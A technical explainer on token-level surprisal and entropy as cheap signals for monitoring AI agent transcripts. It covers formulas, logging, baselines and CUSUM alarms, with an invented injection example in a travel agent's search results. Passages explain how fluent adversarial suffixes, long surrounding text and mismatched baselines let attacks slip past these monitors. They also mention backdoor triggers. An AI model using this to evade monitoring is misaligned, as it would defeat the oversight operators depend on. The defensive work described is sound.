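# Token-level surprisal and entropy as cheap anomaly signals in AI agent transcripts

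## What surprisal and entropy measure in an agent's transcript

Surprisal and entropy are quantities from information theory. For a language model, they measure how predictable a text is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Surprisal is higher when the token that appears was less probable. Entropy is the expected surprisal before the token appears, averaged over all possible tokens and weighted by their probabilities.

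A model has to compute next-token probabilities anyway, so recording surprisal and entropy takes almost no extra compute. Over a long text, the scores form a time series called the surprisal trajectory, and an unusual stretch may mark where something has gone wrong. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools and can produce far more text than anyone has time to read.

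### One run and three ways it can go wrong

In an invented example, a user asks an AI travel agent for the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 May. In its reasoning, the model writes that it should search before it answers. It then writes a tool call, a structured command that names a search function and fills in the cities and the date. The harness, the software that formats the model's prompts and runs its tools, performs the search and gives the model a list of three flights. The model answers that the cheapest flight costs 89 euros and leaves at noon.

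An agent transcript is the full record of such a run, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls a trace or trajectory. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Token statistics describe the text, so they can't show whether the reservation exists.

Now suppose that one airline's entry in the search results contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the traveller's passport number to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the text an agent processes to make it serve someone other than its user. A jailbreak, which usually comes from the user, is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training would have it refuse, such as forging a boarding pass. Some jailbreaks end in an adversarial suffix, a string that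 an automated search has found to make the request succeed. A hallucination can occur without an attacker, for example when the search results leave out departure times and the model supplies a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information "presented as factual".

### The formulas, worked through on four tokens

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The surprisal of the token is

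$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and the entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Perplexity, an older yardstick for language models that *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces to work by Jelinek and colleagues in 1977, is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a stretch of text: $\exp(\text{mean } s_t)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some authors use base 2 and count in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

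Suppose the travel agent has no information about the departure time and has just written "Your". The table shows the next four tokens, using a handful of candidates instead of a real vocabulary of many thousands.

| Token that appears | Probabilities from the model | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | flight 0.5, booking 0.25, trip 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.040 |
| leaves | leaves 0.5, departs 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
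| at | at 0.9, from 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| noon | nine 0.5, ten 0.25, noon 0.125, six 0.125 | 2.079 | 1.213 |
| Mean | | 0.893 | 0.818 |

The last token's surprisal is −log 0.125 = 2.079. The entropy weights each candidate's surprisal by its probability, which gives 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 2 × 0.125 × 2.079 = 1.213. The perplexity of the four tokens is exp(0.893), or about 2.44, so the text was roughly as hard to predict as a series of even choices among two or three options.

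Entropy does not depend on which token appears. If "nine" had appeared instead of "noon", the surprisal would have dropped to 0.693, but the entropy would have stayed at 1.213.

### Tokens the model reads and tokens it writes

An agent's transcript contains text the model wrote, such as its reasoning, tool calls and answer, and text it only read, such as the user's request and search results. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of agents on this division, calling what the agent produces "actions" and what comes back from users and tools "observations". The probability of a whole run is then the product of one factor for each action and one for each observation.

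The model assigns probabilities to both the tokens it writes and the tokens it reads. It samples each written token from these probabilities, as adjusted by settings discussed below. For a read token, the probabilities are a prediction of what another source, such as a person, a database or a web page, would produce. That prediction can be poor even when nothing is wrong.

In the travel example, an injected sentence or a jailbreak appears in the tokens the agent reads, and any obedience to it appears in the tokens the agent writes. A hallucination appears only in written tokens.

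### Why surprisal should match entropy, and when it does not

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it draws a token, and a temperature of 1 leaves them alone. At that setting, token $v$ comes up with probability $p(v)$ and brings a surprisal of $-\log p(v)$. The average surprisal over all possible draws is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t] = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\bigl(-\log p(v \mid x_{<t})\bigr) = H_t .$$

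*Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), a study of how well surprisal and entropy predict human reading, defines entropy in context as the expected value of surprisal.

A single token's surprisal usually differs from the entropy, as it did for "noon", but over a long text the differences average out. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the mean surprisal of text a model generates converges to the mean entropy along that same text. The proof holds even though each token depends on those before it, because the expected value of $s_t - H_t$ is zero whatever came earlier. The main technical condition is that no token the model might generate has a probability below some tiny floor, such as one in ten billion.

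The gap between mean surprisal and mean entropy can be judged against its standard deviation. Each position has its own standard deviation, the typical distance between surprisal and entropy under the model's probabilities. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares and dividing by the number of tokens gives the standard deviation of the mean gap. For the four tokens in the table, this is 0.235. The actual gap, 0.893 − 0.818 = 0.075, is about a third of that, well within what chance produces. If the fourth token had been "gate", at a probability of 0.001, its surprisal would have been 6.9 and the gap more than five standard deviations. Even so, one such token is weak evidence of an anomaly, because rare draws are routine in a transcript of 100,000 tokens. A persistent gap is a better signal. Mudireddy and colleagues bound how often chance alone produces a gap of a given size, but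 the bound rests on a looser argument than the convergence result and is weak in practice, allowing a gap beyond three standard deviations up to 11% of the time.

The experiments fit the theory well. When the open models GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B each scored text they had generated themselves, its surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of its entropy. For Llama, surprisal was several standard deviations above entropy on an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT, and several below on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Llama had evidently memorised these excerpts, since its mean entropy on the *Alice* passage was only 0.11 bits. The gap between surprisal and entropy can therefore be positive or negative. However, the experiments covered only a few texts and two fairly small models. By the theorem, text from a model must show a small gap in the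 long run, but a small gap does not prove that the text came from the model.

A harmless change in sampling settings can also make average surprisal differ from entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the table's last row, this raises the probability of "nine" from 0.5 to 0.73. Average surprisal, still measured with the original probabilities, falls to 0.95, below the entropy of 1.21. If the model always picks its top candidate, surprisal can never exceed entropy, because the top candidate has the lowest surprisal. Average surprisal matches entropy again if the operator computes both from the adjusted probabilities that the model sampled from.

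Missing context does similar damage, as research on detecting machine-generated text shows. Detectors have used the gap between surprisal and entropy for years. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) subtracts a token's expected log-probability from its actual one, which is the gap with its sign reversed. On text that ChatGPT generated for XSum, a dataset built from news articles, this reduced the standard deviation per token from 2.19 to 1.63. Such detectors normally have access only to the finished text. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had an open model continue the same human passages with and without an instruction hidden from the detectors. With the hidden instruction, the scores of machine text moved towards those of human text and detection became much worse. An agent's operator has an advantage because the harness holds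 the whole context, but loses it by scoring a message without the rest of its transcript.

This identity does not hold for tokens the agent reads. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. They scored the user's messages with both the agent's model and the model that had written them, and the two distributions of mean surprisal differed markedly, even though there was no attack. Such a gap is normal for text the agent reads, so an alarm on that text has to compare it with what is usual for that kind of input.

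### What might show in the series

Text unlike its surroundings is the clearest case of high surprisal. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 average at least 10.8 nats of surprisal under any model, and a jumbled adversarial suffix comes partway to that level. An injected sentence in good English is less extreme. Its opening words are improbable in the middle of a list of fares, but the rest follows naturally from them, so surprisal should rise briefly rather than stay high.

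Injection may also disturb what the agent writes next. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) argues that when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the injected text call for different actions, the model's probabilities flatten and entropy rises during the tool call.

Copying lowers entropy because language models are very good at continuing a string that has already appeared in their context. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test, a run of random tokens repeated once. The first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict every token of the second half by looking back. An agent that recites an attacker's string should therefore show very low entropy. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models forced to emit a set phrase by an injected instruction or a hidden trigger from training. Their entropy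 stayed mostly below 0.01, whereas in ordinary answers it reached such values only briefly.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Entropy may rise while competing instructions influence the agent's choice of action, then fall once the model is reciting. A monitor that watches only for high entropy or only for low entropy will miss the other. Low entropy also has many harmless causes. For example, an agent is also reciting when it copies a booking reference from a search result into a tool call. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that questions with one obvious answer can cause harmless low entropy, and their detector runs a second check before it raises an alarm.

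The third candidate is a guessed fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and grading reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain, because admitting ignorance earns no marks. The last row of the table shows what such a guess might look like. The context gives no departure time, and the probability spreads over several hours of the day. But high entropy doesn't always indicate a guessed fact. In the second row, the model is split evenly between "leaves" and "departs", which differ only in wording. Wang and colleagues note that high entropy in machine text is concentrated in a few "forking" tokens that steer what follows, often connectives such as "however" and "thus".

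### What might not show

A measure of fluency is unlikely to catch a well-written attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, point out that newer methods for generating adversarial suffixes search for readable text, which can keep the perplexity of the whole prompt within the range of harmless ones. A persuasive request in a person's own words may not look unusual either.

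Errors can also come with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) found this in 9% to 43% of hallucinations on questions where the model held the right answer, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. It also found that many correct answers came with low certainty.

In agents, even the direction of the relationship between entropy and error can change. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on questions that combine images and text. The wrong runs included a long tail with low entropy when the model answered directly or worked inside the harness OpenCode. Inside another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones. A rule that treats high entropy as a sign of error would have failed in two of these three set-ups.

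### Measuring a detector, and its main rivals

Any detector of this kind scores a transcript and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose two attacked runs score 2.1 and 0.9, and three harmless runs score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. The attacked run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.95 would give a true positive rate of one half and a false positive rate of one third.

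The choice of harmless cases can determine how well a detector scores. Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked ordinary prompts whose perplexities matched those of three fluent attack methods. On these prompts, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC within 0.04 of 0.5 for all six models they tried. Because they matched the perplexities deliberately, the result shows that perplexity can fail completely, but not how often it would fail on everyday traffic.

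The two main alternatives to surprisal are activation probes and text monitors. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while the model runs. The simplest probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the activations at one layer by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum into the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. It needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript and judges it. A common example is LLaMA Guard, which Meta trained to decide whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. Every call to it requires another model run.

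For an operator, the false positive rate often matters more than the AUROC, because attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs contain an attack, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch nine attacks and flag about 100 harmless runs.

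## Recording the series and learning what a normal run looks like

An operator can save token probabilities while the model writes, save them while it reads, or have a second model compute them from the finished transcript. Standard agent logs are unlikely to contain them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods on ten criteria. One criterion covers token counts, delays and costs, but none covers token probabilities.

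### Saving probabilities as the model writes

Anyone who runs an open model has the complete distribution at every step and can compute surprisal and entropy from it right away. With a vocabulary of 50,000, storing every probability for a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take 10 gigabytes at two bytes each, while storing only surprisal and entropy takes 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each. However, those two values aren't enough to compute other statistics that need the full distribution later.

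A common compromise is to save the probabilities of the chosen token and of the K most likely candidates. This is enough to compute surprisal exactly, because surprisal depends only on the chosen token's probability, but entropy has to be approximated. *AlphaDiana* rescales the top K probabilities to sum to 1 and computes entropy from those, which never gives more than the true value and usually gives less. In the departure-time example, the model gave "nine" a probability of 0.5, "ten" 0.25, and "noon" and "six" 0.125 each. Keeping only the top two gives an entropy of 0.64 nats instead of 1.21. The error is small when a few candidates hold nearly all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Two entropy series are therefore comparable only if they use the same K.

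### What commercial interfaces return

Customers of a commercial model can record only the log-probabilities that the provider returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns them for the output tokens in a message's content. The option doesn't cover the prompt, so customers get no log-probabilities for the text the model read. As described, it also leaves out function calls, which come back in a separate field. This is a serious gap for monitoring agents, because they act through function calls. A harness can avoid it by having the model write its actions as code in the message content.

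For current models, access to log-probabilities also depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless this setting is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra return them only with reasoning off.

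Information about older models comes from less authoritative sources. EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's manual, lists a maximum of 20 alternatives per position. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several models in 2026 found that they usually got the chosen token's log-probability, but that requests for alternatives often caused a server error. When those requests fail, an operator can record surprisal but not entropy.

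| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities of output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, with at least 5 alternatives | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex | Yes, but requests for 2 or more alternatives failed | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes; 2 or more alternatives failed at first, and 20 later worked | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 family | No | EvoLink |
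| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |

Other features can also interfere with log-probabilities. A user's bug report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes GPT-5.1 returning an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the developer required the answer in a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned them in the same test. In the Gemini 2.0 period, Jiri_Podivin asked in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* why a request had failed, and was told that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible endpoint. That reply does not show whether Google's native interface or its current models support them.

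Customers therefore cannot record the series themselves for OpenAI's strongest models in the table. OpenAI could record it internally, and customers can use a second model instead.

### Saving probabilities for the text the model reads

Before a model writes its first token, it processes the whole prompt and can predict the next token at every position. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use these predictions to compute the entropy of a user's message. The extra work is turning the model's internal state at each position into probabilities over the vocabulary. Serving software often does this only for the last position, which it needs to continue the text.

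An agent's harness sends the growing transcript back to the model at every step, and servers save time by caching the part they have already processed. A cached passage produces no new predictions, so the operator has to save its scores the first time the model reads it. Saving scores only on that first read also keeps a long web page from entering the record again at every later step.

### Scoring a finished transcript with another model

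An open model can score any existing text, including text from a closed model, in a single pass and without generating anything. A scorer with 7 billion parameters needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token of an agent with 70 billion, but it has to process every token of the transcript, and the transcript has to fit in its context window. Unlike the first two methods, this one adds a meaningful amount of computation.

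For text the agent wrote, the scorer's surprisal mixes two things. Write $p$ for the agent's probabilities at some position and $q$ for the scorer's. The average surprisal that the scorer assigns to the agent's tokens is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = H(p) + \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The first term is the agent's entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and it is never negative. Suppose the scorer gives "nine", "ten", "noon" and "six" probabilities of 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The scorer's entropy is 1.21 nats, the same as the agent's, but the agent's choices have an average surprisal of 1.82 nats under the scorer. The difference of 0.61 nats comes entirely from the mismatch between the two models' probabilities, even though both models are working normally. Checking whether surprisal matches entropy therefore no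 longer works, and an operator has to learn what gap is normal for this pair of models.

Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the scorer's series does not line up with the agent's. Totals per character or per message are safer to compare. The scorer may also lack context the agent had. For example, if a provider hides the agent's reasoning, an action that followed naturally from it can look abrupt.

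Scoring with a second model loses less information for text the agent only read, such as a web page. Neither model wrote that text, so the scorer's surprisal is as valid a measure of how unusual it is as the agent's would be. A second model cannot recover how uncertain the agent was when it chose what to do.

### How entropy varies in a normal run

Even a run without attacks or errors produces a jagged series. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) plots token entropy to find places to hide a watermark in training data. Its method, ACTHOOK, inserts harmless extra actions that a model trained on the data will later repeat when it sees a secret phrase. The transcripts came from three kinds of agent, which solved problems from the MATH benchmark, repaired software in SWE-Smith, and answered SimpleQA's factual questions by searching the web, respectively.

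In all three, entropy tended to jump where an action began and decline as the action continued. Many actions are possible at the start, but once the model has begun writing a search command, much of what follows is syntax. A high-entropy alarm that ignores position would therefore keep firing at the start of ordinary actions.

The pattern was clearest in the MATH plots, which Meng and colleagues computed with Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. It was weaker in SimpleQA, where search results and web pages kept entropy high throughout the run. Meng and colleagues attribute the high entropy to the length of these texts and to outside information that the model can't predict. The plots show the series only for example transcripts, so they don't give the spread across many runs, which an operator would need to set a threshold.

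The same paper reports how much perplexity varies across users' prompts. Meng and colleagues measured it with and without their secret phrases to check that the phrases would not stand out. Without a phrase, mean perplexity was 7.3 on SWE-Smith (standard deviation 1.9), 8.9 on MATH (standard deviation 7.8) and about 83 on SimpleQA (standard deviation above 70). A threshold three standard deviations above the SWE-Smith mean would be 13, and a typical SimpleQA question would exceed it several times over. An operator who moved this threshold from a coding agent to a search agent would therefore get false alarms on almost every harmless question.

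### The harness can reverse the link between entropy and error

A baseline from the right model and task may still be wrong for another harness. *AlphaDiana* tested this more directly than most work on agents by running the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. It used three open models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw), plus a "Direct" condition in which the model gave a single response without tools. For each combination of model and benchmark, all four set-ups had the same sampling policy and the same limit on the length of each response.

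The entropy analysis of the text benchmarks covered Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of very hard expert questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the run ended correctly. A fall in entropy thus shows that the model has become more certain, perhaps because the tool settled a question, but it can still be wrong. Some long runs with low average entropy ended in wrong answers, in both the Direct condition and OpenCode.

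The reversal already described comes from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. Gemma's wrong runs had low entropy under Direct and OpenCode but high entropy under ZeroClaw. Under OpenClaw, the entropy of right and wrong runs overlapped so much that it was little help in telling them apart.

Average entropy also varied with the number of tool calls. In OpenClaw, it was highest for runs with one tool call and lower for runs with more, and correct and wrong runs had similar entropy at each count. In OpenCode, entropy in wrong runs peaked at around four calls. From six calls on, correct runs had higher entropy than wrong ones, so the group with higher entropy can change even within one harness.

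The reversal appeared in one model on one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and the evidence is plots and group averages, with no measured detection rate. Token records for OpenClaw and ZeroClaw were also incomplete on that benchmark. ZeroClaw made little use of tools in this analysis, which may partly explain the reversal, but the experiment did not isolate a cause. Adjusting the average and spread for each harness would not fix the reversal, because the sign of the relationship differs between harnesses. An operator needs examples of failed runs from the harness in use, or an alarm that triggers on both unusually high and unusually low values.

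### Why short texts distort perplexity

Length creates another difference between harmless texts and can make attacks look more or less distinctive than they are. Take a request of $n_r$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_r$, followed by an adversarial suffix of $n_s$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_s$. If the request has little effect on how predictable the suffix is, the mean for the whole prompt is

$$\frac{n_r m_r + n_s m_s}{n_r + n_s} = m_r + \frac{n_s}{n_r+n_s}(m_s-m_r).$$

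Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens at 8 nats each and the request averages 3 nats per token. If the request is 20 tokens long, the mean over both is 5.5 nats and the perplexity is 245. The perplexity falls to 55 for an 80-token request and 22 for a 980-token request, compared with 20 for the request alone. The suffix has the same surprisal in each case, but a longer request brings the average closer to its own.

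This explains a pattern in published attack data. When GPT-2 scores prompts with adversarial suffixes, perplexity falls with length along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. A simulation that varies only the length and perplexity of the two parts reproduces this pattern, so it need not be a property of the attacks themselves. As prompts approach 1,000 tokens, those with a real suffix become hard to tell from those with a harmless placeholder instead.

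Short harmless texts cause the opposite problem, because one rare surname can make a short search query look anomalous. If token surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.79 nats over 10 tokens but only 0.08 over 1,000. A short text scored on its own also contains a larger share of opening tokens, for which the model has little context. Comparing stretches of equal length removes most of this distortion and keeps the rest of a long page from hiding a short attack in the average.

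### Building the baseline

These sources of variation lead to a procedure for deciding what is normal:

1. Label each token by its source: system prompt, user, reasoning, tool call, final answer, or the particular tool that returned it. A web page and a row from a database belong in different groups.
2. Within the text the model wrote, separate the first few tokens of each action from the rest. Leave out markers that the harness inserted, since the model didn't choose them.
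3. Cut each group into stretches of equal length, for example 50 tokens, and compute the mean surprisal and mean entropy of each.
4. Collect these values from runs known to be harmless, and let each run count equally.
5. Standardize each new value against earlier values from the same group.

The fourth step guards against a single long run dominating the baseline. *AlphaDiana* found an example when it counted the types of steps that agents took. Among 75 wrong runs by Gemma in ZeroClaw on one benchmark, tool use made up 61% of all steps, but all of those tool-use steps came from one run. Averaging each run's share of tool-use steps instead gave 1.3%.

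For the fifth step, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. With $m$ for the median of the baseline, the standardized score of a new value $x$ is

$$z = \frac{x-m}{\max(\varepsilon,\;1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD})}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The small floor $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Inside a tool call, a model may assign a probability near 1 to most tokens, which leaves the MAD close to zero. Without a sensible floor, a tiny change would then get an enormous score. Token statistics are rarely bell-shaped, so a score of 3 does not imply the false positive rate that a statistics textbook would give. It is better to pick the threshold from harmless runs, and it takes many hundreds of them to estimate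 a threshold for a 1% false positive rate well.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues take their baseline from the system prompt, which is fixed for a given deployment, so no one has to collect data. They report that ordinary user messages have similar entropy to the system prompt, which makes the comparison reasonable for a chatbot. It is harder to justify for an agent's tool results. The SimpleQA plots suggest that web content normally has higher entropy, and a system prompt in plain English is a poor guide to how predictable a table of fares should be.

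### A harmless page that looks anomalous

Suppose the travel agent opens an airline's baggage fee page, which is full of airport codes, prices and product names. One stretch of the page has a mean surprisal of 3.4 nats. The table compares that value with two invented baselines of nine values each. A real baseline would need many more, but nine are few enough to work through by hand.

| | All text in earlier runs | Web pages in earlier runs |
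|---|---|---|
| Values (nats) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 2.9 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.7, 4.6 |
| Median | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MAD | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.4826 × MAD | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Score of the new page | 9.1 | 0.7 |

The first baseline consists mostly of the model's own sentences, which are easy for it to predict. The fee page therefore looks like an extreme anomaly against that baseline, although it is ordinary compared with other web pages.

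The median is useful because one bad page has little effect on it. If the most surprising web page in the same data had been a corrupted file at 9.0 nats instead of 4.6, the median and MAD would not have changed. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would have risen from 5.3 to 9.8 nats, which would have hidden many later anomalies.

The web baseline removes the false alarm, but it can also miss injected instructions. At a threshold of 3, it flags only text above 4.8 nats, while the mixed baseline flags anything above 1.6. A jumbled string would still stand out, but an injected instruction in fluent English might average 2.5 nats, less than the typical web page.

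### When the baseline expires

A baseline applies to one combination of model, harness and task. A new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or a change in how a tool formats its results can also change the baseline. Saving the version of each component with every run lets analysts tell which runs are still comparable.

Further training of the model is an especially likely cause of drift. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, which lowers the probability of the alternatives. If training moved "nine" from 0.5 to 0.9 and split the rest evenly among the other three times, entropy at that position would fall from 1.21 to 0.43 nats. How far entropy falls over a whole transcript depends on the reward and on whether the training includes a term that preserves variety.

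An outdated baseline can produce both false alarms and missed anomalies. Suppose that a model update lowers the median entropy of reasoning stretches from 0.6 to 0.3 nats and the MAD from 0.1 to 0.05. Against the old baseline, a typical stretch from the updated model scores −2, which looks suspiciously certain. A stretch at 0.6 nats scores 0 and passes as normal, although it would score 4 against the new baseline.

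Training can change a model's predictions more for some parts of a transcript than for others. In the standard recipe that Meng and colleagues describe for training on agent transcripts, the model learns to predict only the actions, not the text that tools return. This directly changes the probabilities of tokens the model writes, while its predictions for tool output such as web pages change only as a side effect.

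Recalibrating for a new model also works differently for the two kinds of text. For text the agent reads, the operator can keep the old web pages and messages and have the new model score them in one pass. For text the agent writes, the new model has to complete a fresh set of harmless tasks in the harness it will use. A different model wrote the old reasoning and tool calls, and differences between the two models would inflate surprisal.

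## Turning the series into an alarm

Write $Z_t$ for the standardized surprisal or entropy of token $t$. A few high scores are routine in a long transcript, so an operator needs a rule for when the scores justify an alarm. The simplest rules differ in how many tokens they combine:

- The whole-text mean averages every score in the text.
- A single-token threshold uses only the highest score.
- A sliding window averages the scores of, say, 50 consecutive tokens at every position and keeps the highest average.
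- CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a set level, and restarts from zero whenever the total would turn negative.

### What each rule catches

Suppose a harmless text has 1,000 tokens whose scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of these thresholds causes a false alarm in fewer than 0.4% of such texts: 0.095 on the whole-text mean, 4.5 on a single token, 0.64 on a 50-token window, and 11 on CUSUM (with a set level of 0.5). The table shows which changes each rule would catch at these thresholds, where "yes" means a chance above 90% and "no" means a chance below 20%.

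| Change within the 1,000 tokens | Whole-text mean | Single token | 50-token window | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token scores 8 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10 tokens score 2 higher than usual | No | No | No | Yes |
| 60 tokens score 1 higher than usual | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 600 tokens score 0.25 higher than usual | Yes | No | No | No |

The whole-text mean suits a slight change that affects most of a text, but a short attack disappears in the average. A single-token threshold catches isolated spikes, most of which are harmless. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a token with high perplexity may just be a rare word, especially if the tokens around it are ordinary. Its detector labels every token as normal or adversarial and adds a penalty wherever the label changes, which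 favours unbroken stretches. It goes through the text forwards and then backwards to find the best labels, so it suits finished transcripts better than live runs.

A window works best when it is about as long as the change. For a related test, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that a wider window can detect smaller shifts but needs a higher threshold, so it reacts more slowly to large ones. An operator rarely knows how long an injected instruction will be, and the best window length also depends on the model, ranging from 1 to 15 tokens across the six models Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested. Their windows did not overlap, which saves computation but can split a short burst between two windows and halve its effect on each. Windows also make a change harder to locate, because the window that triggers an alarm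 may be mostly harmless text.

CUSUM has no fixed window length, so it can catch both short, strong bursts and longer, weaker ones. It is slower than a single-token threshold to detect a large, sudden change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, compares the two methods on independent observations. CUSUM takes an average of 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the single-point threshold. For a shift of three standard deviations, the averages are 2.6 for CUSUM and 2.0 for the single-point threshold. Factories often run both together, according to the chapter, and an operator of AI agents could do the same.

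### The running sum, step by step

The rule for an upward change is

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm as soon as $W_t \ge h$. The constant $k$, called the slack, is the level that a score has to exceed to raise the total, and $h$ is the threshold. The estimated onset of the change is the token after the last one at which $W_t$ was zero.

Take six scores with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$:

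| Token | $Z_t$ | $Z_t - k$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The alarm comes at token 6. The last reset was at token 2, so the onset estimate is token 3. None of the six scores reaches 3, so a threshold of 3 on single tokens would have missed the change.

A reviewer can start reading at the estimated onset, but chance can make that estimate too early. If token 2 had scored 0.9, the total would have been 0.4 instead of zero. The alarm would still have come at token 6, but the estimated onset would have been token 2.

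Both the slack and the resets are necessary. Without them, the total for a harmless text would be a random walk, which wanders further from zero as the text grows and eventually crosses any threshold. The slack lowers the total by $k$ at every token. The resets keep a long harmless passage from building up a negative total that a later attack would have to overcome.

### Choosing the slack and the threshold

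The standard choice for detecting a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations as quickly as possible is $k = \delta/2$, so weaker changes call for a smaller $k$. If scores average 0 when harmless and $\delta$ after the change, the total falls by $\delta/2$ per token on average before the change and rises by the same amount after it.

For a given $k$, the threshold determines how often false alarms occur. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, gives an approximation by Siegmund for the average number of observations before a false alarm:

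$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the formula gives an average run length (ARL) of about 940 tokens, which would mean more than 50 false alarms in a transcript of 50,000 tokens. Raising $h$ to 9.7 increases the ARL to about 105,000 tokens. Because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with $h$, this improvement adds little delay. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation rises from about 10 tokens to about 20.

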